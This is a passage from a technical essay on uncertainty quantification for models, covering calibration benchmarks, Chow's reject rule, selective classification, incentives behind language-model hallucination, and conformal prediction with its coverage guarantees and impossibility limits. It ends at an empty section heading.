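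*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. It also found that agreement works best overall, although the results varied with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

Larger models can be much better at stating their confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. A human volunteer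 with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thin, since its Brier score matches the best one to three decimals and the score mixes calibration with accuracy. It is more telling to compare each score with what a constant forecast would have earned. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 percent of the time, and stating 82.7 percent for every answer would have scored 0.143. Its confidence therefore carried some information about individual answers. The volunteer was right only 70.5 percent of the time, for which a constant forecast scores 0.208, so the volunteer's sense of which answers were doubtful was worth considerably more.

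Results on proofs are similarly uneven. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs, and far larger errors for other models. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one percentage point and Gemini 3.1 by 12. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly well calibrated even though it got only 41 percent of the gaps right.

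Researchers disagree about which of these measures matter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely report calibration and that AUROC is less useful for deployment. Matta and colleagues reply, in effect, that calibration is too easy to satisfy, since the constant forecaster satisfies it. They would also require confidences to obey the rules of probability. For example, a model asked where a film's director was born should be no more confident than when it is given the director's name, because it must also identify the director. By the agreement measure, the Qwen model broke this rule on 31 percent of such question pairs.

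The choice depends on how the confidences will be used. Predicting a total requires only that they be calibrated on the batch. Multiplying them along a chain of steps also requires them to be coherent, and 31 percent is a bad sign for that. Deciding which answers to withhold depends mostly on how the scores rank the answers, and the conjecture scores would have been of some use for this despite their terrible calibration.

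### Chow's rule

Selective prediction means letting a model decline to answer when its confidence score is low. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the model should answer when

p > 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. It dates from 1957 work on character recognition, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) develops it in general form. With c = 0.2, the model answers when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, since 88 and 96 percent lead to the same decision. The estimate must still fall on the correct side of the threshold, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no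 longer the best one when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error among the answers given, but it also lowers the answer rate, the share of questions that get an answer. The forecaster who said 98 or 62 percent could withhold the 62 percent half and cut the error from 20 percent to 2 percent, at an answer rate of 50 percent. The constant forecaster can only answer every question or none.

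*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the answer rate from two kinds of error rate, which are easy to confuse:

errors per submitted question = answer rate × error among answered questions.

In the example, the error rate per submitted question is 50 percent × 2 percent, or 1 percent. A developer can reduce this rate to zero by having the model decline every question, so it means little without the answer rate.

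### Guaranteeing the error among accepted answers

A cost like c is hard to set for applications such as a car that hands control back to its driver. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user choose a maximum error rate instead. The method takes a trained network, a confidence score and a labelled sample, and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below that maximum with high probability. The score doesn't have to be a probability. If it separates correct answers from wrong ones poorly, the method accepts few answers or fails to reach the target, but the error bound it reports remains valid.

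The core is an exact version of the error bar on a test score. If k of n accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit b on the error rate is the solution of

P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the true rate is b) = δ,

where δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. Suppose an accountant fixes a threshold in advance, the model accepts 1,000 questions from the labelled sample, and 5 of the answers are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5 percent. At a true rate of 1.05 percent there would be 10.5 errors on average, and 5 or fewer would turn up only 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 1.05 percent. Hoeffding's inequality would give about 4.4 percent for the same data, and with k = 0 the equation reduces to the rule of three.

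Fixing the threshold in advance matters because someone who tries many and keeps the one with the fewest errors is partly selecting for luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search has to try several thresholds. It halves the range of candidates at each step, which takes about 11 steps for a sample of 2,000, and uses the union bound to give each step an equal share of δ. If 1,000 of the 2,000 answers pass the final threshold and 5 are wrong, the limit on the error rate is about 1.42 percent, a modest increase over the 1.05 percent for a threshold fixed in advance.

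They tested the method on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. They set δ to 0.001, chose the threshold using half of about 50,000 labelled pictures, and checked it on the other half.

| Error limit | Error on the check half | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 38% |
| 2% | 1.89% | 59% |
| 5% | 4.64% | 88% |
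| 7% | 6.29% | 95% |

Error stayed within the limits, and not far below them. When only the network's first choice counted, it answered just 26 percent of inputs under a 2 percent error limit. These networks are long out of date, but the procedure works the same way for any model that produces a confidence score, given a random labelled sample.

### Why language models guess

A language model can decline to answer by writing "I don't know", but models often invent an answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers train and grade models. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

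Part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has seen them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often a new case will involve a fact missing from the sample, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about this share. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times.

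The proof assumes that the probabilities a model gives to whole texts are calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes an earlier version of the argument and notes that later training reduces false statements but worsens this kind of calibration. A model can hallucinate and still have calibrated confidence in its answers. For example, it could invent a birthday and correctly give it a confidence of 1 in 365.

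The rest of the argument is about grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer costs L points instead, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when

p > L/(1 + L).

By Chow's rule, a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile when confidence is above 50 percent, and a 3-point penalty makes it worthwhile above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

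In an experiment with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, they had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply the following figures, with the result for a single answer first and the result with the check after the arrow:

| Model | Accuracy | Answer rate | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
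| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check lowered both error and accuracy for every model, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. With the penalty stated in the questions, the check improved the score at every penalty tried.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that false statements come from the architecture, which predicts text and has no access to truth, and that rewarding abstention therefore can't teach a model when to abstain. That claim is too strong, because a model needs only a signal that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and agreement between two samples was evidently such a signal. But better grading doesn't by itself provide a good signal. In the *Nature* version, the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake.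 When it was 3 or 9 points, all four models earned negative scores without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations for hallucination. Human raters, whose preferences guide later training, tend to favour answers that agree with them, and a theorem by Xu and colleagues shows that no computable model can give the correct answer on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain. This is compatible with the theorem, since a model that abstains makes no false statement but doesn't give the correct answer either. The theorem therefore limits how often an error-free model can answer, but leaves open whether such a model could exist.

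Training can make a model better at deciding when to decline a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught small open models to choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model to output only the right choice left it with about 10 percent of its original mathematical performance. Reinforcement learning preserved about 99 percent and produced better choices.

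One of their comparisons shows why an overall rate is a poor test of such a system. A 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4 percent of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve. But only 79.0 percent of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8 percent of the choices were correct. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so none of these figures is an error rate for a single answer.

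More reasoning has mixed effects. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, in which training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. In their own test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort.

### The rate belongs to a group

A stated confidence of 98 percent, if calibrated, describes all the answers with that score taken together, just as the limit of 1.05 percent describes all the answers that pass the threshold. Some of those answers may carry far more risk than the average. If all 5 of the accountant's errors are among 100 accepted answers about trusts, a client with a trust faces an error rate of around 5 percent, and the model's score may not reveal it.

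An accountant who expects errors on questions about trusts can plan to test them separately. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10 percent, which is looser because the sample is smaller. Splitting trusts further, into family trusts or trusts with foreign property, leaves fewer cases for each limit. Developers can require calibration within many groups at once, but someone has to choose the groups. A question about a family trust with foreign property belongs to the trust group and both subgroups, and each may have a different error rate.

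## Conformal prediction and its average guarantee

A model can give a range or short list of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, rather than giving or withholding a single answer as a selective predictor does. Conformal prediction determines how wide the range or how long the list must be. Its guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate, and doesn't require errors to follow a known distribution. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the general theory in a 2005 book. Most applications use split conformal prediction, a simpler version from 2002 that keeps the labelled sample separate from the training data.

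### The algorithm

Suppose a network estimates the cost of roof repairs from photographs. An insurer wants a range around each estimate that misses the actual cost only 5 percent of the time, and has a labelled sample of 99 repairs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in general form. For the insurer, it has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a candidate answer disagrees with the network. Here the score is the absolute difference between the candidate cost and the estimate.
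2. Calculate the score of the actual cost for each of the 99 labelled repairs.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new repair, return every candidate cost whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 95th smallest error is $600 and the network estimates $8,000 for a new roof, the prediction set is the interval from $7,400 to $8,600. With n labelled examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

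k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If k is larger than n, no labelled score is high enough, and the set has to include every possible answer.

The same steps work for labels. A network that classifies photographs of moles gives each label a probability, and the score can be 1 minus that probability. With a threshold of 0.93, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 7 percent. The set for a clear photograph may contain only "benign", while the set for an ambiguous one may contain both "benign" and "malignant".

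### The rank argument

We can prove this by ranking the new repair's score, which nobody can calculate yet, together with the 99 labelled scores. If the 100 repairs are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the new score is below the threshold, at most 94 labelled scores are smaller, so its rank is 95 or less. If it is above the threshold, at least 95 labelled scores are smaller, so its rank is 96 or more. The interval therefore contains the actual cost with a probability of exactly 95%.

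In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability. The "+ 1" matters most for small samples. With 20 labelled repairs, the 19th smallest score covers 95 percent of those 20, but a new repair falls within it with probability 19/21, or 90.5 percent. The rule picks the 20th score, which gives 20/21, or 95.2 percent.

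### What the user can choose

This argument does not depend on the quality of the network. If the network estimated $5,000 for every roof, the intervals would still have 95 percent coverage, but they would be too wide to be useful. The width also depends on the choice of score, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the most important decision in applying the method. Errors on large repairs are probably larger, so the insurer could divide each error by the estimate, which would give narrow intervals for cheap repairs and wide ones for expensive repairs.

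The insurer has to choose the network, the score and the miss rate without looking at the 99 labelled costs. If it tried ten scores on those repairs and kept the one with the narrowest intervals, it would be selecting partly for luck, as with confidence thresholds.

Exchangeability depends on the data and can fail. If the 99 repairs date from before a sharp rise in the price of timber, a new repair is likely to have a larger error than most of them, and the rank argument no longer applies. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method can handle some of these mismatches. Even when exchangeability holds, the 95 percent is marginal coverage, which is an average over all repairs. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee that coverage for every individual roof.

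Metrologists could also use conformal prediction. For the network that estimates a power plant's output, they would set the width of a conformal interval directly from the differences between individual predictions and the recorded output.

### Variation between labelled samples

The 95 percent is also an average over possible labelled samples. The insurer has only one, and if its 99 repairs happened to be easy to estimate, the threshold is too low for every later repair.

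The size of this effect is known exactly when the cases are independent and the scores have no ties. Each labelled score can be replaced by the share of all possible repairs that score lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The true coverage is the share at the threshold, which is the 95th smallest of the 99 shares. It therefore follows the Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95 percent and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44 percent of labelled samples lead to a true coverage below 95 percent, and one in 40 leads to less than 90 percent. With 999 labelled repairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

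An insurer who wants more assurance can raise the threshold from the 95th smallest score to the 98th. The true coverage is then at least 95 percent for about 96 percent of labelled samples.

Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, discuss a simpler bound by Vovk. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over labelled samples, the true miss rate of split conformal prediction is at most

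α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound is loose because it follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For 99 examples and δ = 5 percent, it allows a miss rate of 17.3 percent, while the Beta distribution gives 9.0 percent.

Bian and Barber also show how weak an average guarantee can be. A method that covers every new case for 95 percent of samples, and none for the other 5 percent, has a marginal coverage of 95 percent. Split conformal prediction can't come close to this extreme, but Bian and Barber prove that full conformal prediction can with some training algorithms. Full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside by retraining the model for each candidate answer.

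### A radiotherapy dose with 90 percent coverage

Before radiotherapy, planners work out how much radiation each part of the body should receive. Networks trained on past plans can predict this dose. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) added intervals to such predictions for head and neck cancer. They averaged the outputs of 16 networks trained on 200 patients. On 100 other patients, the averaged prediction was off by 2.5 grays (Gy, the unit of radiation dose), compared with the roughly 70 Gy that the main tumour target receives. They randomly split these 100 patients into a labelled sample of 50 and a test set of 50, and repeated the split 25 times.

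A dose map consists of many thousands of voxels, small cubes of tissue that each have their own dose. Voxels from one patient resemble each other, so they aren't exchangeable with voxels from the next patient, but patients can be exchangeable with each other. Each patient must therefore contribute a single score. Brodeur and colleagues first used the patient's largest voxel error, which gives intervals that contain the correct dose in every voxel for 90 percent of patients. They then used the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors, which allows the correct dose to fall outside the interval in up to a tenth of the voxels.

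| What must hold for 90 percent of patients | Achieved | Width, organs at risk (Gy) | Width, tumour target (Gy) | Width, rest of body (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every voxel covered | 91% | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| 90% of voxels covered | 90% | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| The same, with errors scaled by the networks' disagreement | 90% | 15.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| 90% of voxels covered in each region, with separate thresholds | 90–91% | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |

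The achieved rates match the theory. With 50 labelled patients, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, and the expected coverage is 46/51, or 90.2 percent. The rates varied by about 5 points between splits, close to the roughly 6 points the theory predicts for samples this small.

The widths are less encouraging, since an interval 45 Gy wide is of little use for a target that should get 70 Gy. A single bad voxel can determine a patient's score, and the resulting threshold applies to every voxel in every new patient. Large local errors are common where the dose falls off steeply, because a small shift in position changes the dose a lot. Allowing a tenth of the voxels to fall outside their intervals makes the intervals much narrower, but those voxels could all lie in one organ. The separate thresholds in the last row prevent this for the target, the organs at risk as a group and the rest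 of the body.

Brodeur and colleagues also point out that a patient can have more than one acceptable plan. A clinician may spare the left salivary gland by giving more radiation to the right one, or the reverse. Intervals that allow for both plans must be wide at both glands, so they also include a plan that damages both, which no clinician would want. Part of the width therefore comes from treating one of several good plans as the only correct answer.

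### Controlling other losses

Sometimes a partial miss matters less than a complete one. Suppose a network outlines tumours on scans, and a hospital wants to add a safety margin so that, on average, no more than 5 percent of a tumour lies outside the outline. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends the method to losses like this. The loss for a scan must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never increase as the margin λ grows. If ℓᵢ(λ) is the share of tumour i outside the outline at margin λ, the hospital chooses the smallest λ for which

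(ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the largest loss the new scan could have. With 99 labelled scans and α = 5 percent, the losses may total at most 4, an average of about 4.04 percent. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule permits four misses among the 99, which puts the threshold at the 95th smallest score. Split conformal prediction is therefore a special case of this rule.

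To prove this, suppose someone also knew the new scan's loss and picked the smallest margin at which all 100 losses average at most 5 percent. The choice doesn't depend on which scan is new, so by exchangeability the new scan's expected loss is at most 5 percent. The hospital's margin is at least as large, because the hospital assumed the worst about the new scan, and a larger margin can't increase the loss.

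An average loss of 5 percent could mean that the outline misses a twentieth of every tumour, or the whole tumour in one patient out of 20. A hospital that cares about the difference should choose another loss, such as one that equals 1 when more than a tenth of the tumour lies outside the outline and 0 otherwise. A related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, limits the expected loss with a stated probability over labelled samples. This reduces the risk from an unlucky sample. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used the method to limit the expected share of missed voxels in dose calculations.

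### Removing unsupported claims from a text

Free text has no numerical distance from the truth that could be used to build an interval, but a program can make a text safer by deleting parts of it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) turned this into a conformal method. A language model splits each text into separate claims, and a scoring program rates how well supported each claim appears to be. For every text in the labelled sample, someone also determines which claims are actually supported. The text's score is the highest rating of any unsupported claim in it. A biography with a correct birth year rated 0.9, a correct university rated 0.7 and an invented prize rated 0.6 therefore scores 0.6. With 99 labelled texts and a 5 percent miss rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, and the program deletes every claim in a new text rated at or below the threshold. By the rank argument,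 at least 95 percent of new texts will then contain no unsupported claim.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested this on systems that search Wikipedia, decide whether to search again, and then write an answer. They used 60 questions from each of three collections, with 30 as the labelled sample and 30 as the test, and averaged over 100 random splits. These are the results for a 95 percent target:

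| Model and questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 81% → 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 65% → 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 85% → 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 71% → 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 65% → 91% |
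| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 67% → 95% |

The guarantee covers all questions, including those that end up without an answer, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. When GPT-6 Luna does answer one of the Natural Questions, the risk that the answer contains an unsupported claim is about 11 percent, not 5 percent.

An earlier experiment with a fixed search procedure had similar results. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that 95.8 to 97.2 percent of all filtered answers were fully supported, compared with 55.6 to 76.0 percent before filtering. The rank argument predicts 30/31, or 96.8 percent. The filter kept between 4 and 31 percent of the claims. In both experiments, the model that wrote the answers also judged which claims were supported, using the sources and, in the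 earlier experiment, a reference answer. The guarantee therefore applies to the model's own judgments, and any mistakes in them are a separate source of error.

With only 30 labelled questions, a 95 percent target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores, so a single bad answer determines it. At a 92.5 percent target, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the share of HotpotQA questions for which any of GPT-6 Luna's answer remains rises from 36 to 67 percent.

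However, more labelled data doesn't solve the problem. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, used 300 texts on each of eight kinds of subject, including cities, films and inventions. The coverage target was only 80 percent, yet the standard method deleted 81 to 90 percent of the claims written by Mistral 7B, a small open model, including about 82 percent of the correct ones. This is probably mainly because the ratings separate true claims from false ones poorly. A long text also gives a false claim many chances to get a high rating. Coverage was close to 80 percent overall but ranged from 73 percent for landmarks to 86 percent for inventions.

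Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, note that filtering can only remove information. They therefore propose checking whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question, and find that it often doesn't when the factuality target is high. They also find that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another score claims as well as large language models do, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

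### Sets of sampled answers

For questions with short answers, a developer can sample several answers from the model and return those with good scores, aiming to include at least one correct answer. Each labelled question contributes the score of its best-scoring correct sample, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five sampled answers per problem and a coverage target of 95 percent. The standard method reached 95.1 percent coverage but kept an average of 4.73 of the five answers, so it hardly narrowed the choice. Ye and colleagues reduced the average to 2.35, with 94.8 percent coverage, by adapting the threshold to the difficulty of the problem and dropping all answers sampled after the best accepted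 one. A more cautious variant that didn't drop those answers kept an average of 4.59.

Keeping only the top-rated answer to each problem did better than any of these on average and was correct for 96.4 percent of the problems. The ratings evidently ranked the answers to one problem well but were hard to compare between problems, and a single threshold relies on that comparison. A developer could use the rank of the best correct answer as the conformal score instead of its rating. The guarantee would be the same, and the sets would probably be much smaller. On TriviaQA, the standard method met its 80 percent target with 1.43 answers per question.

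When none of the sampled answers is correct, no threshold can help. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate the lowest miss rate a developer can ask for. If 12 of 99 labelled questions have no correct answer among their samples, this minimum is 12/100, or 12 percent. The risk control rule needs 13 percent, because it also allows for a miss on the new question. The developer cannot meet a target of 5 percent, even by returning every sample.

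Li and colleagues tested five open models on six question sets, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. Coverage generally met the target when the permitted miss rate was above the floor and fell short when it was below. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but each additional sample lowered it by less.

Some earlier studies avoided the problem by removing labelled questions that had no correct sample. This makes the guarantee invalid for new questions, because nobody can identify and remove such questions among the new ones without knowing the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, keep all the labelled questions and record how many samples each one needs before a correct answer appears. They then apply the conformal method to these numbers. With 99 questions and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, the 90th smallest number is how many samples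 to draw for a new question. If ten or more of the 99 questions never get a correct answer, that number is infinite. In their tests with four models on TriviaQA and a set of medical questions, a 10 percent limit led to failure rates between 8.2 and 9.1 percent.

### What a budget of misses costs

Conformal intervals can be combined into an error budget. Suppose a storm damages 20 roofs, and the insurer wants to limit the error in the total estimated cost. If all 20 intervals contain the actual costs, the total is off by no more than the sum of their half-widths. By the union bound, the insurer can keep the chance of any miss to at most 5 percent by allowing each interval a 0.25 percent chance of missing.

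This requires many more labelled repairs. The threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n, which means that

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

For α = 0.25 percent, the insurer needs at least 399 labelled repairs, compared with 19 for a single estimate at 5 percent. For 100 roofs, the minimum is 1,999. The intervals also become wider. If the errors follow a normal distribution, reducing the miss rate from 5 to 0.25 percent increases the half-width from $600 to about $925, and 20 such half-widths add up to about $18,500.

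With 399 repairs, the threshold is the largest error among them, which varies a lot from one set of 399 to another. The true miss rate averages 0.25 percent, but its standard deviation is also about 0.25 points. One set in 20 leads to a miss rate above 0.75 percent, which raises the union bound for 20 roofs from 5 percent to more than 15. An insurer who wants to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is no more than 0.25 percent needs about 1,200 labelled repairs, by the rule of three.

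If the labelled repairs come from many earlier storms, the insurer could treat each group of 20 roofs as a single case, as Brodeur and colleagues treated each patient, and score it by its largest error. A 5 percent miss rate then requires 19 groups, or 380 repairs, so the saving is small. The groups must also be exchangeable with the new one, which is doubtful if the new storm is unusually severe.

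Researchers have begun to divide miss rates among the steps of a language model's work in the same way. Rehman and Yeh describe a 2026 method called MiCP, which gives each turn of a model's reasoning a share of an error budget and uses the shares to decide when the model can stop.

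## Why data alone cannot bound the error of a single answer

A method with 95 percent marginal coverage misses one case in 20, and the misses can all fall on the same kind of case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a likely range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. If patients under 25 make up 5 percent of the total, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and coverage would still be 95 percent. The 95 percent figure would then badly mislead a 22-year-old patient.

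Each patient would prefer conditional coverage, which is a 95 percent chance of a correct range given everything the doctor knows about that patient:

P(the correct answer is in the set | question = x) ≥ 95 percent, for every x.

A "question" here can be any input, such as a patient's record or a photograph. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proved that data alone can't guarantee a useful bound on the error of the answer to a single question.

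### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises:

1. The method assumes nothing about the distribution of questions and answers, except that all cases are independent draws from it.
2. The labelled sample is finite.
3. The exact question at hand has zero probability of appearing in the sample.
4. Coverage must be at least 95 percent at every question, whatever the distribution.

If the answers are numbers, it follows that the prediction set for the question has infinite expected length.

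*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof that compares two possible worlds. Suppose the insurer from the previous section wants an interval for the repair cost of one roof, given its photograph. The first world is the actual one. The second is identical, except that a roof with exactly this photograph is equally likely to cost any amount from zero to $1 million to repair.

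1. The labelled sample almost surely contains no roof with exactly this photograph, so the insurer would see the same data in both worlds.
2. The method has only the data and the photograph to work with, so its interval for this roof is the same in both worlds.
3. In the second world, the interval must contain the cost 95 percent of the time. Since every cost up to $1 million is equally likely, the interval must take up at least 95 percent of that range on average, or $950,000.
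4. The interval must therefore be at least $950,000 wide on average in the actual world too, even if similar roofs there always cost between $7,500 and $8,500.

The $1 million range was arbitrary. With a range of $1 billion, the same steps give an average width of at least $950 million, and the range can be made as large as we like, so no finite width is enough. A larger sample doesn't help, because even a billion labelled roofs would almost surely not include this photograph.

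For a finite list of labels, Vovk proves that each label must appear in the set with at least 95 percent probability, so a classifier with 1,000 labels would return at least 950 of them on average. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that this is no better than ignoring the question and returning every possible answer 95 percent of the time and nothing the other 5 percent.

Split conformal prediction avoids this result because its guarantee holds on average over photographs, and changing the costs for a single photograph of probability zero does not change that average.

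The first premise matters most. If an analyst assumes that the answer depends linearly on the inputs, with normally distributed errors of constant variance, the textbook prediction interval has exactly 95 percent coverage for every question. This assumption rules out the second world, in which one photograph follows a different rule from the rest.

### Settling for most questions

A user might give up the fourth premise and ask only that most questions have decent coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives what the average guarantee already implies about this. If more than 10 percent of questions had coverage below 50 percent, those questions alone would produce an overall miss rate above 5 percent. With an average miss rate of 5 percent, at least 90 percent of questions must therefore have coverage of 50 percent or more. In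 general, for a miss rate α and any share δ,

P(coverage at the question ≥ 1 − α/δ) ≥ 1 − δ.

| At least this share of questions | has at least this coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% |

The last row is uninformative, since coverage can't be negative. Up to 5 percent of questions could have no coverage, like the patients under 25, which is why the bound is compatible with the impossibility theorem. The bound also doesn't identify which questions have poor coverage.

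Colombo gets a better bound when coverage varies little between questions. If its variance is V, at least 90 percent of questions have coverage of at least 95 percent − 3√V. On four standard datasets, Colombo's estimates of V range from 0.007 to 0.015, which would raise the bound from 50 percent to between 58 and 70 percent. These estimates are weak evidence because they rely on coverage among each question's nearest neighbours, which number only about the logarithm of the sample size, or six for a sample of 1,000. With six neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.008 even if coverage were 95 percent for every question. Averaging over neighbours also hides a question whose coverage differs from its neighbours'.

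### Protecting every large group

A hospital might tolerate poor ranges for a few rare patients as long as no large group fares badly. Barber and colleagues therefore consider a guarantee of 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of cases, whatever defines the group.

The insurer can ensure at least 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of cases by raising overall coverage to 99.5 percent. Even if all the misses, 0.5 percent of cases, fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 5 percent. This requires wider intervals and many more labelled repairs. If the insurer's errors are normally distributed and its 95 percent intervals extend $600 either side of the estimate, 99.5 percent intervals extend about $860 either side and require at least 199 labelled repairs instead of 19. Protecting every group with at least 1 percent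 of cases would require 99.95 percent overall coverage, with intervals extending about $1,070 either side and at least 1,999 labelled repairs.

Barber and colleagues prove that no other method does much better. If questions never repeat, any method with the 10 percent group guarantee must produce intervals that are, on average, at least 95 percent as wide as the narrowest ones that cover 99.5 percent of all cases.

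Suppose every question has one right answer and a method misses 5 percent of questions. Those questions form a group with no coverage, and adding an equal number of other questions makes a group of 10 percent with 50 percent coverage. Nobody could pick out this group beforehand, but a guarantee for every group of this size applies to it. To guarantee 95 percent coverage, the method must therefore miss at most 0.5 percent of all questions. The same limit holds when answers seem to vary randomly, because if no question occurs twice, nobody can tell from a finite sample whether the answers are random or depend on some fine detail of the question.

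### Questions that repeat

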